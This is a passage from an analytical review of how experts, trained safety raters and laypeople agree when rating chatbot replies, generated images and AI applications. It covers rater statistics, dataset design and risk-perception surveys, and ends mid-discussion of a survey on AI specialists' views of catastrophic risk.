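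Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better calibration could not resolve it, although they acknowledge in their limitations that more calibration might. The boundaries ratings are their best evidence. A careless rater would not give a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that a colleague had given a 4, and both psychiatrists could explain and defend their standard. Research they cite also gives reason to expect disagreement. In field trials of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, clinicians who assessed the same patients reached kappas between 0.20 and 0.78, depending on the diagnosis, even though they could talk to the patients.

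The evidence for the other seven factors is much weaker. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so the study did not measure how often they would disagree with their own earlier scores. The researchers held the interviews after the ratings and searched them for explanations of differences they had already found. Most people can give a sensible reason for what they did, whether or not it guided them at the time. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook. Psychiatrist A treats children and adolescents and has four years of experience, while Psychiatrist B treats adults and has thirteen, so specialty or personal habit could explain some of the differences that the paper attributes to clinical philosophy.

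The calibration session also provides little evidence about how much training can reduce disagreement. The researchers did not measure agreement before it, so it may have halved the disagreement or changed nothing. They kept it short because they feared, reasonably, that longer discussion would produce conformity instead of independent judgement. As a result, they did not find out how much of the disagreement more discussion would have removed.

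The wording of the scale is part of the problem. A reply scores 2 for boundaries if it gives no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. The constructed reply fits neither description because it has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep, so A and C each had to decide which half of the description of a 2 mattered. Two yes-or-no questions would avoid this: does the reply tell the user that it comes from an AI, and does it recommend professional help? A and C would probably give the same answers, but they would still disagree about whether a missing disclaimer makes a reply unacceptable. The organisation that commissions the audit has to decide that, because training shouldn't be expected to settle it.

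The study had no lay comparison group, so the low agreement doesn't show whether psychiatrists are better or worse at rating the safety of chatbot replies than people without their training.

### Physicians judging one criterion at a time

HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 for testing language models, divides the rating of a reply into much smaller judgements. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and a grader decides whether a reply meets each one. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models that includes HealthBench, counts 48,562 different criteria. Another 34 criteria, validated by several physicians, apply to many conversations and cover critical behaviours such as referring emergencies.

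The agreement data cover only those 34 shared criteria, so they do not show how well physicians agree on criteria written for a single case. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a lower range of agreement from HealthBench itself, 55% to 75%. That range probably refers to macro F1, a score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even when one is much rarer.

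The physicians' 22.5% split corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.38, because they chose "met" 77% of the time. The three psychiatrists' ICC, pooled over all factors, was 0.269. The two figures come from different material and scales, but they do not suggest that a yes-or-no format is enough for good agreement.

The physicians disagreed in a different way, though. Differences in overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and removing the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so no HealthBench physician clearly stands out as psychiatrist C did. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians agreed no more often on cases from their own specialty, but the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference.

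The criterion physicians applied explained 15.8% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% their model leaves unexplained as noise in how individual physicians respond to individual cases. This overstates the disagreement, because the model has no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between replies that physicians agreed on. The rate of split verdicts implies that disagreement makes up about 60% of the variation.

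Their most useful finding is that graders disagreed more often when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked information that someone could have supplied. Among the conversations that an earlier physician panel had sorted by type of uncertainty, graders disagreed in 28.0% of such cases, compared with 13.2% of cases without uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where medicine itself has no clear answer. Psychiatrist B described the same difficulty to Jafari and colleagues, saying that each rater has to imagine the user and may imagine a different person. Giving every rater the same short description of the user would be a simple remedy, though probably a partial one, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

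### A more concrete form for suicide risk

The best evidence that experts can agree about dangerous conversations comes from VERA-MH, a chatbot safety test that the mental-health company Spring Health is developing. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which 15 licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations with users who might be at risk of suicide. The clinicians had little training and an early version of the scoring guide. When two of them rated the same conversation, their verdicts matched only 43% of the time.

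The company then rewrote the guide and trained a new set of raters. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six psychologists, counsellors and therapists rated 90 new conversations, with three of them rating each conversation. The form had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts or gave crisis resources. For each of five dimensions, fixed rules turned the answers into one of four verdicts: best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. Alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82), and pairs of clinicians agreed in 83% of comparisons.

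The increase from 43% to 83% is large enough to matter, but the form, the training, the raters and the conversations all changed at once. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, where they may have learned the same approach to risk, and the researchers gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. The authors also hold equity in the company. The chatbots' behaviour varied more than the replies in Jafari's study, which makes a high alpha easier to reach. Clinicians chose "best practice" in 31% of ratings and "high potential for harm" in 24%. Still, these conversations were about suicide, so experts can agree on the subject.

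When the clinicians disagreed, the disagreement was often extreme. In 27.5% of the mismatched pairs, one clinician chose best practice and the other chose high potential for harm. This happens because, under the rating rules, the most serious fault determines the verdict on a dimension, so two people who differ on a single item can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

The form also decides in advance some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. The guide classes a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it is an AI as suboptimal with low potential for harm. A rater with A's outlook can no longer call such a reply best practice, and one with C's outlook can't fail it for that alone. They would agree because Spring Health had already made the decision. This is useful for an audit, which needs a stated requirement, but a high alpha does not show that the requirement is right. *VERA-MH*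 (2026), a later description of the test, says the guide is expected to keep changing as clinical consensus changes.

### Smaller units and clearer questions

Other studies support the idea that agreement depends heavily on what experts judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians reached an average alpha of 0.598 on whether answers were correct, but only 0.208 on how difficult the questions were. The same physicians made both judgments, so a lack of expertise or care cannot easily explain the gap. Emotional support isn't always hard to rate. Two experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) rated 60 supportive replies for three defined features and reached a kappa of 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. With only 60 replies, the kappa for endorsing could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

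*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) directly compared two ways of rating answers to patients' questions. Six physicians judged 300 answers, with three physicians per answer, rating some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. The table shows Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters guessing at random would use every category equally often. It therefore tends to be higher than Cohen's kappa when one verdict dominates. The sentence ratings have two values because the researchers analysed them both individually and combined into one verdict per answer.

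| What physicians judged | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

Physicians agreed more on facts, which they can check one at a time, when they rated an answer sentence by sentence. They agreed much less on relevance, presumably because a sentence that looks irrelevant alone may be necessary to the answer. Agreement on risks was low whether they rated sentences or whole answers. A missing warning doesn't belong to any particular sentence, and the physicians may have differed about which warnings an answer needed. A list of required warnings for each question, like HealthBench's case-specific criteria, might help more than rating smaller units.

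Jafari and colleagues' eight factors probably also need to be rated in different ways. Raters could judge correctness sentence by sentence and disclaimers with yes-or-no items, but they may need the whole reply to judge empathy. Rating individual sentences takes longer. Physicians took 460 seconds to rate up to six sentences of an answer and 239 seconds to rate the answer as a whole. But Bologna and colleagues found that ratings of only three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings of six, so rating three would cut the sentence-by-sentence work by about half.

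## Crowd raters and trained safety raters on the same outputs

Two datasets include the comparison with laypeople that the study of psychiatrists lacked, although most of the outputs are not medical. In one, laypeople and trained safety raters judged the same chatbot conversations, and in the other they judged the same generated images. The trained raters fall somewhere between laypeople and domain experts. They know how to apply a written safety policy but may have no professional knowledge of the harms it covers, such as ethnic stereotyping.

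### Chatbot conversations

*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a collection of safety ratings that keeps every rater's answers along with their age, gender and ethnicity, whereas most datasets of human ratings keep only the majority verdict on each item. One part, DICES-350, has 350 conversations of up to five turns with LaMDA, a Google language model from before ChatGPT. The people talking to LaMDA were told to provoke an unsafe answer. Raters then judged the last reply in each conversation on 16 points, such as whether it could help someone cause serious harm. In the version discussed here, 104 raters each judged all 350 conversations, for a total of 36,400 judgements.

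Trust and safety experts, who know the company's policies in detail, labelled the same conversations. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, explain that developers usually treat such "gold" labels as the right answers and measure the crowd's accuracy against them. The experts also sorted the conversations by degree of harm, rating 40% benign, 20% debatable, 20% moderate and 20% extreme. Each conversation has only one such label, so the data do not show how often two experts would have disagreed. The experts' use of "debatable" suggests that they saw no clear answer in a fifth of the conversations.

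A later analysis of the lay ratings used a Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for school tests to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates a rater's severity from a conversation's harmfulness:

log-odds of an "unsafe" rating = harmfulness of the conversation + severity of the rater

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If a conversation has a harmfulness of 0, a rater of average severity (0) flags it with a probability of 50%, a strict rater (+1) with 73% and a lenient one (−1) with 27%. If the harmfulness is 3, the probabilities are 95%, 98% and 88%. A rater's severity therefore matters most for borderline conversations. The model can estimate both harmfulness and severity because everyone rated the same conversations, but it measures severity only relative to the other raters. If all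 104 raters were too lenient, every conversation would appear less harmful than it is.

The analysts added terms for the rater's ethnicity and gender and for the topic of the conversation. Asian raters flagged 39.1% of conversations, White raters 28.7% and everyone else 33.9%. Over 350 conversations, that is about 137 flags from a typical Asian rater and 100 from a typical White rater. The model estimates the difference between White and Asian raters at −1.05 in log-odds, so a White rater's odds of flagging a given conversation were about 35% of an Asian rater's. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 25 White and 21 Asian raters, and its standard error of 0.47 gives a range of 14% to 88%. It also applies only to conversations about gender and sex, the model's reference topic. On health, the gap seemed to shrink to about −0.37, but this change was not statistically significant.

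The analysts call the percentages "detection rates", which assumes that the flagged conversations were unsafe. They did not compare the flags with the expert labels, so the Asian raters may have found more real problems or raised more false alarms.

The analysts also simulated teams of three to ten raters. Average reliability rose from 62.2% for teams of three to 69.0% for teams of eight and 70.3% for teams of ten, and they recommend diverse teams of eight to ten. Their evidence for size is stronger than their evidence for diversity, because the more diverse teams also tended to be larger. Among teams of eight, the best mix (three Asian raters, two White and three others) reached 70.1%, only 1.1 points above the average for that size. The analysts give no formula for reliability, so it is unclear what 70% means in practice. Reliability cannot simply be how often two team members agree, because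 that would not rise with team size.

### Generated images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, compared crowd raters with trained safety raters on 1,000 images. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, an open internet challenge in which participants looked for harmless-sounding prompts that made an image generator produce something harmful. Five professional raters trained in safety policy then marked each submission as safe or unsafe, or said they were unsure. Rastogi and colleagues call these raters experts in this paper and "policy raters" in the later paper that released the data.

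For the lay ratings, the researchers used the platform Prolific to recruit about 630 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, split evenly among 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 images from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others. Every image received about 32 lay ratings.

On average, 4.09 of the five trained raters gave the same answer about an image. This understates how well they usually agree, because the researchers chose images on which the trained raters had disagreed with each other or with the participant who submitted the image.

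| Trained raters who said "unsafe" | All submissions (5,219) | Images in the study (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,768 (34%) | 366 (37%) |
| One | 447 (9%) | 228 (23%) |
| Two | 219 (4%) | 165 (17%) |
| Three | 196 (4%) | 134 (13%) |
| Four | 281 (5%) | 52 (5%) |
| All five | 2,308 (44%) | 55 (6%) |

If "unsure" answers are ignored, the counts imply that about 4.7 of the five agreed on an average submission. (The text of the 2024 paper says that all five called 36.6% of the study's images unsafe, but its own table shows that none of them did.)

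The selection of images also affects the main result. For about 25% of the images, most trained raters said "safe" while the lay raters' most common score counted as unsafe. In DICES, by contrast, experts called more conversations unsafe than the crowd did, and Rastogi and colleagues suggest that images may be more ambiguous than text. But the researchers had removed nearly all the images that everyone considered harmful. A majority of trained raters had called 53% of all submissions unsafe, compared with 24% of the images in the study. The 25% therefore does not estimate how often trained raters miss harm in ordinary work.

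The lay raters also answered a different question. They rated how harmful or offensive they found an image and how harmful or offensive others would find it, and the researchers used the higher of the two scores. Average scores were about 1.0 for harm to oneself and 1.3 for harm to others, so using the higher score made the lay raters look stricter. The result also depends on the threshold for counting an image as unsafe. An image whose most common score is 1 is unsafe at a threshold of 1 but safe at a threshold of 2.

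### Which laypeople agreed with the trained raters

Which lay group came closest to the trained raters depended on what was compared. Black raters matched them best on images showing bias. White raters seldom scored any kind of image 3 or 4, but when they did, the trained raters usually agreed that it was unsafe. Latinx raters were the least aligned with the trained raters overall.

On images that all five trained raters had judged unsafe, the scores of Black women aged 18 to 27 roughly matched that verdict. On images that all five had judged safe, the scores of White men of the same age matched the trained raters' verdict. These results may reflect how strict each group was more than how well it recognised harm. A group that gives every image a high score will match the trained raters on unsafe images, and a group that gives every image a low score will match them on safe ones.

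Lay raters who shared a background did not agree much either. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), the later dataset paper, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 for the whole pool and 0.33 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, the most cohesive of the groups defined by age and ethnicity. Both values are far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. A rater's ethnicity, age or gender therefore predicts poorly how that rater will judge a particular image.

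The makeup of a panel still changed some verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then compared their average scores. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images in the bias category that the other panel would probably have passed, or about 6% of the category's 450 images. An organisation that hired only one group would therefore get the same verdict on most images but could regularly miss a certain kind.

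The images that trained raters passed and laypeople flagged mostly concerned bias. Trained raters and two automated safety filters all passed 307 of the 450 bias images (68%), compared with 38% of the sexually explicit images and 35% of the violent ones. The papers don't count the images that all five trained raters passed and most laypeople flagged, but South Asian women aged 44 and over often gave higher scores even to images that all five had passed. Comments from other lay raters suggest what kind of harm they had in mind. One objected to a picture of Argentinians living "a stereotypically poor life", and another wrote that a secretary does not have to be a woman.

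### Errors or a different standard

If the trained raters' labels are the standard, laypeople who depart from them are making errors. The low agreement among lay raters fits this reading, since at most one side of each disagreement can be right. The reasons they give also fit. According to *Just a strange pic* (2025), people judging the safety of generated images often mention poor image quality, distortion, or a mismatch between the picture and the prompt. A hand with seven fingers would not normally break a safety policy, so a rater who was supposed to apply the policy but marked the image down for the hand would be judging quality instead of safety, which is criterion shift. Some lay raters also based their scores on guesses about what would offend other people, which Rastogi and colleagues think may exaggerate the harm.

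Wang and colleagues argue instead that the two groups have different expertise. Trained raters know the institution's policy, and laypeople know from their own lives which things hurt them. When laypeople flag an image that the policy allows, they may therefore have found a gap in the policy. The disagreement was concentrated on bias, which supports this view, because careless lay ratings would have produced disagreement about every kind of image. Wang and colleagues also cite research by Patton and colleagues on Twitter images, in which community members recognised gang-related items that social work students had missed despite training on gangs. Whether an object signals gang membership is largely a matter of fact, so the community members knew something that the students did not.

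The trained raters could also have missed harms that their policy covered. Adversarial Nibbler listed stereotypes and bias among the harms that participants could report, so its safety rules may have included them. The trained raters might have overlooked violations or applied a stricter test of what counts as a stereotype. More policy training could help in that case, but not if the policy leaves the harm out.

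The existing comparisons cannot isolate the effect of training, because the two groups also answered different questions. A better experiment would have both groups answer both questions and would focus on the disputed images.

| Question for both groups | If lay flags are errors | If the policy omits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image break this written policy? | Laypeople still flag images that the policy allows | Laypeople pass most of the disputed images |
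| How harmful do you find the image? | Trained raters see little harm in the disputed images | Many trained raters also consider them harmful |

The second question would need careful interpretation, since trained raters might see no harm because there is none or because nobody on the team belongs to the group in the picture. Researchers would therefore have to record the trained raters' backgrounds, which neither image paper could report. It would also help to show raters some images twice, a few weeks apart. If lay raters changed their minds at random, that would support the view that there was no harm. If their objections stayed the same, that would at least rule out carelessness, though it would not prove them right, since a person can misunderstand an image the same way twice.

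Both readings are probably correct for some images. An auditor checking compliance with a policy has good reason to prefer raters who know the policy. But those raters' labels are a poor standard for finding out whom a product will offend, because a policy can only cover the harms its writers thought of. Part of the disagreement in the psychiatrists' ratings was also about which standard to apply.

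### How many raters an item needs

Even a well-chosen lay panel gives unstable verdicts if it is small. If 60% of a population would call a reply unsafe, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe only 68% of the time. With 25 raters, the figure rises to 85%. If 90% of the population would call the reply unsafe, a majority of five will do so 99% of the time. Extra raters are therefore most useful for contested items, which are also the items on which raters' backgrounds make a difference.

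According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, a team from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied the same problem for comparisons between two AI models. They simulated thousands of ways to divide a budget between items and raters, using rating patterns from five real datasets. The usual one to five raters per item often gave unreliable results, and the team generally recommends more than ten. Using many items with few raters each is better for measuring only how often a model matches the majority verdict, while using fewer items with many raters is better for measuring how well it reproduces the whole spread of opinion. About 1,000 ratings can then be enough.

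*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) gives a much more demanding estimate. In its simulations, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in all, when it measured the average distance between a model's scores and the human ones. The two results are compatible, because the required number of ratings depends on the measure and on how similar the models are.

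Both estimates may be too low if they don't account for strict raters being strict on every item. Suppose that raters on a 100-point scale differ in severity with a standard deviation of 10, and that each score also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 20. An organisation collects five ratings for each of 1,000 replies and averages them all. With new raters for every reply, the standard error would be √((100 + 400)/5,000), or about 0.3 points. If the same five people rate everything, it is √(100/5 + 400/5,000), or about 4.5 points. Adding replies barely reduces this error, because the five raters are just as severe on the new ones. If 100 raters share the work, the standard error falls to about 1 point. When the same people rate two models, some of this error cancels out in the comparison, since a strict rater is strict with both.

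*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined this effect with real rating data. When the simulation tracked each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item in the DICES data rose from 40 to 100 for one measure. In a dataset of toxic comments, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters handled separate batches of items. Few safety evaluations could afford 100 raters per item, so estimating each rater's severity with a model like Rasch's and correcting for it may be more practical. This works only if raters have enough items in common to be compared.

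### Laypeople who search for problems themselves

Lay auditors' knowledge may be most useful when they can choose their own inputs, since raters can only object to the outputs they are shown. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets users compare the images a generator produces for two prompts, look at what other users have found, and write a structured report that others can discuss and verify. In a preliminary study, one participant asked for "An African man and his car" and suspected that the generator linked objects to people in a biased way. The participant then added "in the U.S." and later "in Africa" to see what changed, which a rater with a fixed set of images could not have done.

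The preliminary study also suggests that laypeople need some guidance. Only one of the 11 participants drew on their own identity and experience without prompting, but participants often found problems once they did. One participant noticed more in pictures of places where they had lived. In the main evaluation, 45 users audited the image generator Stable Diffusion over three weeks, and 10 practitioners from companies working on generative AI reviewed the system and the users' reports. The practitioners found the reports insightful and could imagine using the system in their own work. Their approval does not show how many of the reported problems were real or whether trained auditors would have found them anyway.

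Adversarial Nibbler offers a rough check of this kind, because its participants also chose their own prompts and trained raters reviewed the results. The raters judged 53% of the submissions unsafe by majority vote. The other 47% include either many false alarms or many harms that the policy doesn't cover. Either way, the open search produced thousands of images that trained raters agreed were harmful.

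Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 members of the public to audit descriptions of 13 government AI systems, such as one that detects immigration fraud and one that allocates housing. The participants first watched a short video about AI bias and had to pass a test on it. They then saw how a fictional social worker would audit a hiring system. Each participant audited up to three systems, rated the risk of a mistake from 1 to 5, and selected the groups the system might harm.

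Jackson and colleagues conclude that participants could distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones, because their ratings rose with "expert-coded" severity. However, the experts were the researchers themselves, and each step on their five-point severity scale added only 0.14 points to the participants' ratings. The largest discrepancy was for a system that evaluates teaching materials. The researchers gave it the lowest severity score, but participants rated it 4.00, slightly above the 3.86 they gave the housing system, which had the researchers' highest score. The participants may have misjudged the system, or they may have thought of consequences for schools that the researchers had not.

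Stable differences between participants accounted for about 37% of the variation in risk ratings, so here too some people were consistently stricter than others. Neither gender nor minority status had a significant effect, whereas ethnicity did in the DICES data and both gender and ethnicity did in the image data. However, the sample was so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

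Participants were less thorough in identifying who might be harmed. In 81.5% of cases they selected at least one of the groups the researchers had listed, but on average they found only 52% of those groups. They usually recognised risks to ethnic minorities and often overlooked parents and older or younger people. The example of Eric may have influenced these answers because it drew attention to social inequality. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that the participants were online workers standing in for the people these systems affect. Someone who has waited years for public housing might notice problems that both the participants and the researchers missed.

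## AI specialists and the public rating the same AI applications

The members of the public who audited government AI systems had only a short description of each one. Surveys about AI in general give people even less information, often a single phrase such as "AI carries out medical diagnoses". Because their questions have no right answer, these surveys can show whether AI specialists and laypeople judge differently, but not who judges better.

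In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared how 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI specialists rated 71 such phrases. Each participant rated a random 15 on how likely the development was within ten years, how much risk it posed to them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall, which Brauner and colleagues call its value. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

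| | AI specialists | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 | +12.5 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 | −15.4 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 | +20.5 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 | +15.7 |

All four differences are statistically significant but small compared with the ratings' standard deviations of about 60 points. The absolute levels of the ratings mean little because they depend on which scenarios were included, such as "AI destroys humanity". The two groups' average value ratings for the scenarios were similarly ordered, with a correlation of 0.86, although the groups disagreed sharply about some scenarios.

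| In ten years, AI … | Risk: specialists | Risk: public | Value: specialists | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flies airplanes autonomously | −13.0 | 37.0 | 43.5 | −7.2 |
| decides on medical treatments | 12.8 | 45.9 | 38.5 | −15.1 |
| administers justice | 39.5 | 64.6 | −12.3 | −43.3 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 61.5 | 45.8 | −51.0 | −21.9 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 62.3 | 38.2 | −59.4 | −32.5 |

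The specialists were much less worried than the public about AI that flies planes or chooses treatments. They seem to have been more worried about surveillance and discrimination, which does not fit the idea that specialists simply like AI more. But only about 25 specialists rated each scenario, so a gap of less than about 25 points could easily be due to chance.

### How heavily each group weighs risk

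Two people can agree that an application is risky and still reach different verdicts if one of them cares more about risk. To measure this, Brauner and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings and used regression to find the equation that best predicted a participant's value rating from their risk and benefit ratings:

AI specialists: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

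Specialists who saw 10 points more risk in AI than other specialists, but the same benefit, rated its value about 2 points lower on average. Among the public, the difference was 3.6 points. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk in the specialists' value ratings and about twice as much in the public's, so Brauner and colleagues conclude that specialists discount risk more heavily than the public does.

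Suppose that both groups give an AI system that decides on loans a risk of 50 and a benefit of 20.

| | AI specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −10.1 | −3.6 |
| Effect of risk (50) | −9.8 | −18.1 |
| Effect of benefit (20) | +12.5 | +14.1 |
| Predicted value | −7.4 | −7.6 |

The public subtracts nearly twice as many points for risk as the specialists do, but the two groups' verdicts are almost identical because the specialists start from a lower value. If the risk were 80, the specialists' verdict would be −13.2 and the public's −18.4.

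The public's verdicts were more negative on average mainly because the two groups saw different amounts of risk and benefit. The difference in how they weighted risk and benefit explains little of the gap. Putting the public's average risk and benefit ratings into the specialists' equation gives −20.1, very close to the public's actual average of −19.7. In a regression that combined the two groups, the public's verdict was even about 4 points more favourable than the specialists' at the same levels of risk and benefit.

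The loan example also uses these equations to score an application, although they compare people with one another, not applications. In an appendix, Brauner and colleagues repeat the analysis with the average ratings of each scenario. Risk then has a weight of −0.483 for specialists and −0.504 for the public, so the difference between the groups almost disappears. Benefit has a weight of 0.795 for specialists and 0.710 for the public. With the appendix equations, the loan system would score about −15 among specialists and −10 among the public.

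The two analyses may differ because some members of the public answered from a general feeling about AI. Someone who dislikes AI might rate every scenario as risky, useless and bad, which would make risk appear to weigh heavily in their verdict. This explanation fits the correlation between risk and benefit ratings, which was −0.64 across people for the public and only −0.30 for the specialists, but about −0.5 across scenarios for both groups.

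### Other differences between the groups

Participants rated the risk to themselves, and AI specialists may face less personal risk than other people. They rated the risk of AI threatening their professional future at −13.3, compared with 15.1 for the public, and both ratings could be accurate. Brauner and colleagues also asked about risk to society but left those answers out of the analysis because they correlated strongly with the answers about personal risk. Despite that correlation, the gap between the groups could still have differed in size for societal risk.

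Men also made up a larger share of the specialists (78%, or 93 of 119) than of the public (48%). *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports a national survey of 1,489 people in which white men saw much smaller risks than everyone else, including white women. Nonwhite men and women gave similar ratings, so sex alone doesn't explain the pattern.

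Sex alone is unlikely to explain the gap between specialists and the public. The share of men differed by about 30 percentage points between the two groups, so if men rated AI's risk 10 points lower than women did, the imbalance would account for only about 3 of the 15.4 points. To account for the whole gap, men would have to rate the risk about 50 points lower than women.

Other differences could add to this. The specialists' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. The specialists answered in English and the public in German, so a phrase may have sounded more threatening in one language. Brauner and colleagues recruited specialists through their own contacts, public email addresses and referrals, which may have attracted people who like talking about AI. Of the 119 specialists, 77 came from Germany. This is less of a problem for the comparison, since the public sample was also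 German, but it limits how far the results apply to specialists elsewhere.

Fewer than half of the specialists, 57 of 119, described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. Another 51 called themselves well informed, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge. If expertise lowers perceived risk, the gap with the public should be wider for the 57 than for the other 62. Comparing the two groups would be a useful check, because they probably have more in common with each other than either has with the public.

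### The older dispute about experts and risk

Psychologists were debating such comparisons long before the current interest in AI. Paul Slovic, a pioneer of the rating method that Brauner and colleagues used, argued that experts tend to equate risk with expected deaths, while laypeople also consider whether a hazard is dreaded, unfamiliar or beyond their control. On this view, the two groups can know the same facts and still give different ratings. In a 1985 study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 15 experts' judgments of various risks were also closer to the true annual numbers of deaths than laypeople's judgments were.

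In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine existing studies and found little evidence that experts judged risk differently from the public or more accurately. Most of the studies had not measured accuracy, and none had matched the groups on characteristics such as sex, age and education. A later study of the millennium bug, like Brauner's survey, also compared unmatched groups. Its experts were 93% male with a mean age of 38, while its laypeople were 63% male with a mean age of 48.

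*An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared accuracy by asking insurance underwriters and university students how often people die from various causes. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures. Both groups ranked the causes well, but they overestimated how likely people were to die from them and underestimated how much more common some causes were than others.

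Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) matched their participants much more closely in *Aviation Risk Perception*. They compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees, all Turkish men who had attended the same military schools. The trainees rated 5 of 13 kinds of incident, such as bird strikes and electrical failures, as significantly riskier than the pilots did, and the pilots' ratings corresponded more closely to how often the incidents happen. Experience can therefore change risk judgements even among people of the same sex and similar schooling, although the pilots were also about 11 years older.

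AI specialists may not have the same advantage. The pilots received an investigation report after each accident and discussed it with colleagues. Thomson and colleagues describe a framework by Bolger and Wright in which expert judgement is likely to be good when the task resembles the expert's daily work and reliable feedback is available. For someone who builds image classifiers, rating whether AI will divide society in ten years meets neither condition. Specialists' knowledge should be more useful for predicting which tasks AI will be able to perform, but feedback on those predictions may also take years.

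### Newer surveys of both groups

Other surveys also show that specialists see more benefit in AI, but their results on risk differ. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,260 responses from researchers around the world, collected in mid-2024, with 2023 surveys of the UK public. Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Yet when asked to select possible harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Agreement on which harms are most likely is compatible with Brauner's results, because two groups can rank harms in the same order while one considers them all less serious.

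O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues that grouped AI scientists and members of the public by their views of AI's risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. This fits the weaker link between risk and benefit ratings among Brauner's specialists.

The size of the gap can depend on how a survey asks its question. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, put the same questions to 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, whom they recruited through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site. Among the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. But in the surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues compare, the public seemed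 less strict than the researchers. Among the public, 37% chose explicit permission, compared with 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers. A quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Leaving out these answers raises the public's share to about 49%, roughly the same as the researchers'.

### AI specialists who disagree with one another

Average ratings also hide large differences among the specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI specialists about catastrophic risks from future systems. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Two thirds worked in academic research, 16% in industry and 9% in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI from causing serious harm. They rated how much they agreed with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

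Field describes two clusters of opinion. People in the "controllable tool" cluster believe that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster believe that advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. On average, safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

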